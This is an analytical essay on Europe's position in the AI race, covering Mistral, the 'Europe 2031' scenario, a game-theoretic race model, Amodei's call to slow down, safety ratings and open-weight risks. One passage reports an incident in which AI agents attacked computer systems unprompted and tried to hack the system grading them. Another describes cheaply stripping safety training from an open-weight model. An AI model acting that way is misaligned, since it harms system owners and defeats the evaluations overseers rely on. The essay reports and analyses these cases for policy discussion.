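The precedent is not quite as bleak as she suggests. Spotify, a Swedish company, became the world's largest music-streaming service on American phones, and the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in 2024 after Spotify complained about Apple's rules. Apple took a large share, but far from everything. An application developer can also switch models more easily than Spotify could persuade its listeners to switch phones.

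The supplier can also sell directly to the customer, which is worse than raising its price. At the end of January 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal tasks such as reviewing contracts, and within days shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell sharply. Legora raised its money almost nine months later, so its investors had seen the danger and still thought lawyers would pay for specialised software.

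Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, stands between the camps. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race to build ever larger models, but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI. This seems sensible, since a buyer who knows how to make something usually gets a better price for it. Her position leaves open how much knowledge is enough, and whether people can acquire it without training a very large model.

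The Commission's actions are closer to Lemke's advice than von der Leyen's speech is. In February it opened a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June, Petryszyn (2026) reported in *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* that the Commission had chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, to make an open model that works in 24 languages. According to 观察者网, the Commission also launched a €30 billion plan in July for seven AI computing centres. The minimum size for the model is less than half the size of Mistral's Large 4, so this is hardly a bid to overtake OpenAI, but the Commission is still trying to build AI.

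Two weeks before the speech, France and the Netherlands said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026) that they wanted to "double down on targeted European action on frontier AI model development and access". Von der Leyen instead promised industrial AI initiatives for November. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists them as covering health, transport, food, manufacturing, and defence and space, where the Commission believes Europe has the data.

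### European companies that want to build AGI

Several European companies have the goal that Mensch mocked in 2024. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Investors gave it about $1.1 billion in the spring of 2026, before it had a product. Silver wants to build a superintelligence that discovers knowledge through trial and error instead of learning it from what people have written. His earlier program AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing against itself without studying human games.

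If he is right, a lead in today's language models may matter little. A latecomer with a better method could overtake the leaders, which would be good for Europe and would undermine the view that the current leader is bound to win. There could still be a single winner, since the latecomer might then pull far ahead of everyone else.

Poolside, which makes AI for programmers, also aims at AGI and thinks software is the quickest route to it. It set up in Paris in 2023 but has since become harder to call European. In October 2025 it announced plans for a vast data centre in West Texas.

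H Company, another Paris start-up, raised $220 million in May 2024 and spoke of reaching "full AGI". Three of its five founders left that August. It now has a different chief executive and sells agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, a retreat much like Aleph Alpha's. Its record suggests that $220 million is a small sum for pursuing AGI, but is little evidence about whether AGI is possible.

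These founders can want to build AGI and still expect several companies to manage it, so none of them has to accept the whole winner-take-all account. They do show that disbelief in AGI is not a distinctively European trait. The most successful AGI laboratory founded in Europe is DeepMind, in London, which Google has owned since 2014.

### The "Europe 2031" scenario

A group of mostly European researchers, policy advisers and investors agrees with Mensch that Europe is running out of time, but disagrees with him about nearly everything Europe should do. Their scenario, "Europe 2031", appeared on 11 June 2026. It runs to 18,000 words, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message*, and follows a European civil servant who can't persuade her superiors that AI is moving fast.

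Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a scenario in which Europe's trouble starts with a push for sovereignty. In 2027, Germany and France propose that critical public services use only European AI. Criminals then use an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos to launch a wave of ransomware, which locks victims out of their computers until they pay. The organisations that had already switched to weaker European suppliers suffer most. The United States and China respond by banning open frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent than before.

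By 2029 computing power is so scarce that Washington rations AI by country. Most of Europe is put in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve Europe's allocation. In 2030 an American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. A year later Washington tries to seize control of ASML, and Europe has to choose between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China and declining alone.

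No single company wins in this story. A handful of people in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing hold the power, so it is closer to Amodei's account of rival countries than to a race among firms. Europe's fate depends on access to frontier models, and the authors think it unlikely that Europe can still compete meaningfully in building large language models. They would rather bring tens of gigawatts of data centres to Europe, partly with American partners, in return for guaranteed access. They would also form a coalition with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also control parts of the supply chain. Europe's own effort would go into robotics and industrial AI.

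The next day, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its best models. That order supports the scenario's premise that Washington may decide who gets access to a model, though the order lasted 18 days and the scenario's rationing lasts for years.

The authors say the story is plausible but not a prediction. It requires many things to go wrong in sequence. If five developments each had a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all five happening would be only about 17%. Europe could decline in other ways, so this is a reason to doubt this particular story more than the general worry.

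Europe 2031's *About* (2026) also defends its authors' trust in Silicon Valley, whose predictions, it argues, have held up far better than those of European sceptics. This is roughly right about the direction of progress but gives the predictions too much credit on timing, as Elon Musk's forecast for 2025 shows.

### The objections to it

Jo Caudron argues that Europe should leave this race for a slower one aimed at putting AI to good use. He thinks the scenario's remedy would deepen the problem, because using more American chips and models to close the gap would make Europe more dependent on the United States. American suppliers also remain subject to American law wherever their servers are. He cites the Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The June order is better evidence for his point, because it concerned access itself and no contract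 with Anthropic could have overridden it.

Caffarra makes a similar complaint more sharply. She accepts that Europe needs more computing power but asks why American companies should build it. She also accuses the scenario of implying that Europe should accept almost any terms for access. That is somewhat unfair, since the scenario calls for keeping the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and having governments screen foreign purchases of European manufacturers. Her better objection is that these conditions won't last.

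She develops it in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), which mainly attacks an essay by Anton Leicht, whose advice also shaped "Europe 2031". Leicht proposes that American laboratories supply the models and European industry supply the factories and data. Each side would need the other, so neither could exploit the arrangement. Caffarra replies that the need won't stay equal. Once a manufacturer has connected a model to its designs, prices and correspondence, and runs it on the supplier's computers, it can no longer switch to another supplier, whatever the contract promised.

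Her case is in some tension with her argument that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the American ones. If they are good enough to replace an American model, a manufacturer does have an alternative. The two claims are consistent only if leaving is hard mostly because of the integration, not the quality of the model. In that case, a factory could use American models fairly safely if it prepared to change suppliers, as Cornelißen recommends.

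Caffarra also asks who pays for these proposals. The scenario's authors say they did most of the work in their free time, with limited funding from Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, and none from the AI industry. One of them does research at Google DeepMind and another invests in AI companies, though all took part in a personal capacity. *Europe 2031: a response and call for open-ended inquiry*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more useful concern about influence. It argues that American companies and officials already exploit Europe's weakness in technology to press for deregulation. A frightening story about that weakness could help them even if its authors, who support the EU's code of practice for AI, don't intend it to.

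Caudron disagrees most fundamentally about how much the best model matters. He compares frontier models to a Ferrari, which would be useless for public transport in Paris. Cargo bikes, minibuses and trams would serve the city better, and he says last year's AI models will likewise be good enough for the great majority of tasks. This view suits his work advising executives and boards on how to transform their organisations, but he is probably right about most office work.

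The comparison fails where people compete. A tram in Paris doesn't have to be faster than one in Shanghai, but a European drug company may lose a patent to a rival whose AI found the molecule a month sooner. Defending a network against criminals is the same kind of competition.

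## Would a world of many developers race less?

Step 4 of the winner-take-all account is that being first outweighs other aims, most worryingly safety. If nobody can win outright, developers have less to gain by cutting corners, so they should race less in a world with many developers. But the leader would also have more rivals close behind, which could push them to race more, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

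### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

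The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and in a disaster everyone gets 0. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. The leader wants to be careful and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The follower can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.5. If it lets the leader win, it expects only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So the follower chooses the lower safety level, and the leader has to lower its own too.

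This stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.6. The follower would then have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.3, and it can get the same payoff by doing nothing (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

More generally, if the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower expects s − Δ from overtaking and s(1 − e) from holding back. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 40% in the example, but it would be 70% if e were 1 and zero if e were 0.3 or less.

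In this model, a leader can give up some of its lead to make its work safer, so a small lead makes a race dangerous. This is awkward for Mensch, who argues that nobody is far ahead. If the gap in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues then let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and calculated the average chance of disaster. Their formulas give these results when µ is 1:

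| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More hostility between teams always increases the danger. More teams usually do too, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

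The researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they have no idea how good anyone is, because teams that know they are closely matched push each other to cut safety to almost nothing. Real developers are probably nearer the bottom row of the table, since public rankings show how good everyone's released models are.

The percentages depend heavily on setting µ to 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the worst possible capability to the best. If capability mattered ten times as much, the risk with two bitter rivals who know each other's strength would fall from 67% to about 10%. So the model is useful for seeing whether each change raises or lowers the risk, but much less useful for predicting how dangerous the real race is.

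### What if there are several winners?

The model has exactly one winner, so adding Mistral as another racer would misrepresent Mensch's view. He also disputes the model's prize, e, which is the difference between winning and watching someone else win. If OpenAI built AGI but Mistral could still run a profitable business and European hospitals could still get good AI at a fair price, e would be low.

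The European view therefore implies more teams and lower stakes (e), and the table shows that these changes can cancel out. When everyone's capability is known, two teams with e = 1 face a 67% chance of disaster, and so do five teams with e = 0.5. With five teams and an e of 0.1, the risk would drop to about 22%. On this reasoning, a world of many developers is safer if losing the race is only slightly worse than winning it.

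Mensch expects competition to lower the stakes of the race, but some people have proposed lowering them by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model to companies that promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. The paper also points out that the original model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. In a smaller accident, though, most of the damage may fall on others, such as a hospital whose computers an AI agent breaks into. A developer then has less reason to be careful than the model assumes, however small the prize is.

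The model also assumes that only the winner's safety matters, because nobody else finishes. This assumption is a bigger problem for the idea that many developers are safer. If five companies each build AGI and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. A single company with a 20% chance would be slightly safer, even though it is four times as likely to cause a disaster as any one of the five.

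On the other hand, the model has only one round, while real developers release new systems every few months. They can learn from one another's accidents before anyone builds something able to cause a catastrophe. This supports the case made by Europeans who expect gradual progress, such as Yann LeCun. The support is weaker if AI improves too fast for developers to learn from one accident before the next.

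### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of one of the leading laboratories, asked for a slower race in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was his alarm at what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them.

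Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

People had asked for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want to stop training models, and his plan has three parts:

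- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this straight away, whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that everyone complies.

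This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues suggested from their race model, which is that teams could agree to be more careful than competition would otherwise let them be. Evaluators would make such an agreement easier to believe. But they could also make the race fiercer if they spread news of how good each company's next model is. They can avoid most of this risk by reporting whether a company keeps its safety promises without revealing its capabilities.

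Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch said it was raising the money it needed to "train bigger and more powerful models", Constantin reported. Loeve and colleagues quoted Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, as calling the debate "irrelevant" for European companies because they first had to catch up. Germany's digital ministry said that halting AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty.

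In the race model, Mistral's refusal to slow down does little harm for now. A leader has to worry about its closest rival, so OpenAI and Google limit how careful Anthropic can be, while a company as far back as Mistral does not. In a long slowdown, however, followers that kept going would limit how long the leaders could hold back. If the best Chinese models are eight to ten months behind, as private tests suggest, American companies that stood still for a year would lose their lead, and Mistral would be much nearer the front.

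Europeans could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still reject the plan. He wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company that is behind would therefore be agreeing to stay behind. An agreement would be more attractive to Europe if the leaders offered something in return, such as guaranteed access to their models. In the race model, that would lower e for the followers.

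### Racing without hoping to win

A company can race hard without any hope of dominating the world. In the model, enmity depends only on how much worse it is to lose than to win. A developer that expects to gain €10 billion by winning has the same reason to hurry as one that expects to lose €10 billion if another developer wins.

Mensch's case for European AI is mostly about what Europe could lose. At London Tech Week in June 2025, he warned that American companies controlled access to their models and that a country needs to be able to switch such systems on and off itself, according to iFeng's *美管制Anthropic正中对手下怀 “欧洲版OpenAI”：不该依赖美国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. He objected to letting Mythos scan the French army's code because the resulting dependency would be nearly impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against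 letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*.

Mensch's two-year deadline implies that Europe couldn't catch up later if it fell behind. If so, it might be worth taking large risks to keep up, whereas a temporary lag would merely be expensive.

The US order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models was meant to reduce one danger, but it probably made this worse by giving Europe a stronger reason to race. Nolan (2026) observed in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that the order made Mistral's offer of independence look more appealing than ever.

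Warnings of catastrophe may not help either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models racing when a disaster would harm every competitor, whoever causes it. In this model, the players race however large the disaster would be, because staying out does not protect them. For example, Paris would suffer from an accident in San Francisco whether or not it had joined the race. The result depends on the assumption that the winner gains a sizeable advantage, which Mensch disputes.

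Whether Mistral is "racing to AGI" depends on the definition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says an actor is racing if it mainly aims to speed up its own development so that it reaches AGI before others. Such an actor has reasons to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Mistral will not slow itself down, but Mensch mostly says he wants to catch up, and he isn't asking anyone to hold the Americans back. Anthropic, by contrast, offers to slow down but also wants export controls that slow China.

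Amodei also fears dependence. One of his reasons for building AI is that authoritarian powers might otherwise control it. Caudron says that every argument for the sprint comes down to "if we don't build it, someone else will", which applies equally to Amodei and Mensch. Unlike someone who wants to rule the world, a developer racing out of fear can stop once it feels safe. If Mistral caught up and still refused to slow down, fear of dependence would no longer be a good explanation for its racing.

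### How careful is Mistral?

Mistral scored lowest of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It got an F overall, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. It got a D- for sharing information and an F in the other five areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. Anthropic scored highest, with only a C+.

The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, so it has firm views on how developers should behave. Its scores combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely a model performs in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Because transparency counts, a careful company that publishes little could score badly.

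Mistral's F for "existential safety" is unsurprising, since Mensch has called extreme risks science fiction, and no company scored above a D+. Its F for current harms is harder to excuse, because those are the harms he says deserve attention.

The grades are also evidence about followers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places, and the same three companies led the capability rankings that autumn. The companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from three continents and were all trying to catch up. Followers may have scored worse because they cut corners, or because rich companies can afford more safety staff and longer reports. Neither explanation suggests that a world with more followers would be more careful. The leaders have not always shown restraint, though. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported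 the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models grew more powerful.

Mistral has also made promises under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it said in July 2025 it would sign. The code's chapter on safety and security covers models above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Large 4 is probably above that threshold. Two months on 4,000 chips is about 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds, so the model would pass the threshold if each chip performed 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a reasonable guess for recent Nvidia hardware.

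Signatories to that chapter commit to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", as quoted by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The code defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice. Mistral's F for safety frameworks a year later is hard to reconcile with that commitment. But signatories send their frameworks to the European Commission and need not always publish them in full, so Mistral may have disclosed more to the Commission than to the public.

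Most of what Mistral publishes is rules for its customers. Its usage policy, archived by ConductAtlas as *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, forbids them to create malware or bypass safety filters. In *Child abuse prevention*, the company commits to principles for preventing child sexual abuse when it develops, deploys and maintains its models.

Mistral's clearest recent example of testing before release is the three-week preview of Large 4 for outside testers. This was sensible, because problems are much harder to fix after publication. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, so unless the testers received newer versions, they tried a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

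An older outside test was more favorable. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons, gives the model, combined with a separate filter that checks what it writes, the second-highest of five safety ratings for its answers in French. This fits Mensch's 2023 comment to Sifted that the best way to ensure safety was to start with a model that can answer any prompt. The approach works well for a company that keeps the filter on, but someone who downloads only the model can leave the filter out.

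### Can open weights be safe?

Supporters of open weights make two safety arguments. They say open weights spread power, since no company or government can decide for everyone what AI may do. They also say open weights allow inspection, since researchers can study a downloaded model's internal workings and publish their findings without asking permission.

Amodei's evaluators would see how a company trains its models, which the weights alone do not reveal, and they could raise the alarm before release. But the company has to let them in, and there would be few of them. It would be better to have both these evaluators and inspection of the weights.

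The main argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back once they are published. Mistral AI keeps some weights private and treats a leak as a security incident. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* describe them as "highly confidential" and require customers to report any unauthorised access immediately. After Mistral publishes a model, it can still forbid people to write malware with it, but it can't see whether they do.

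Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve this. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

The American order in June illustrates both sides. Mensch objects that somebody else could switch off a European customer's AI, but the same power let Anthropic withdraw a model whose safeguards had failed. Nobody can withdraw a model from users who already have its open weights, which benefits criminals as well as hospitals.

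So far the risk has been limited because open models are behind closed ones. If a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, defenders have several months to use that model before criminals can download something equally good. Mistral is trying to close the gap between open and closed models, which would remove this safety margin.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a partial remedy by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still far above the previous Kimi's 33%. Hacking depends largely on understanding software, so a model that is good at programming can work much of it out.

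The method looks more promising where dangerous work depends on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered information relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for small models. The models still couldn't supply the missing information after a good deal of further training meant to teach it, but they could use it if someone put it in the prompt.

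Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in December, even though Moonshot had given up some hacking ability. If that is typical, developers have less reason to cut corners than in the race model's more pessimistic results. Mistral instead promoted Large 4's skill in cybersecurity, which is as useful to someone attacking a bank as to a bank checking its own software.
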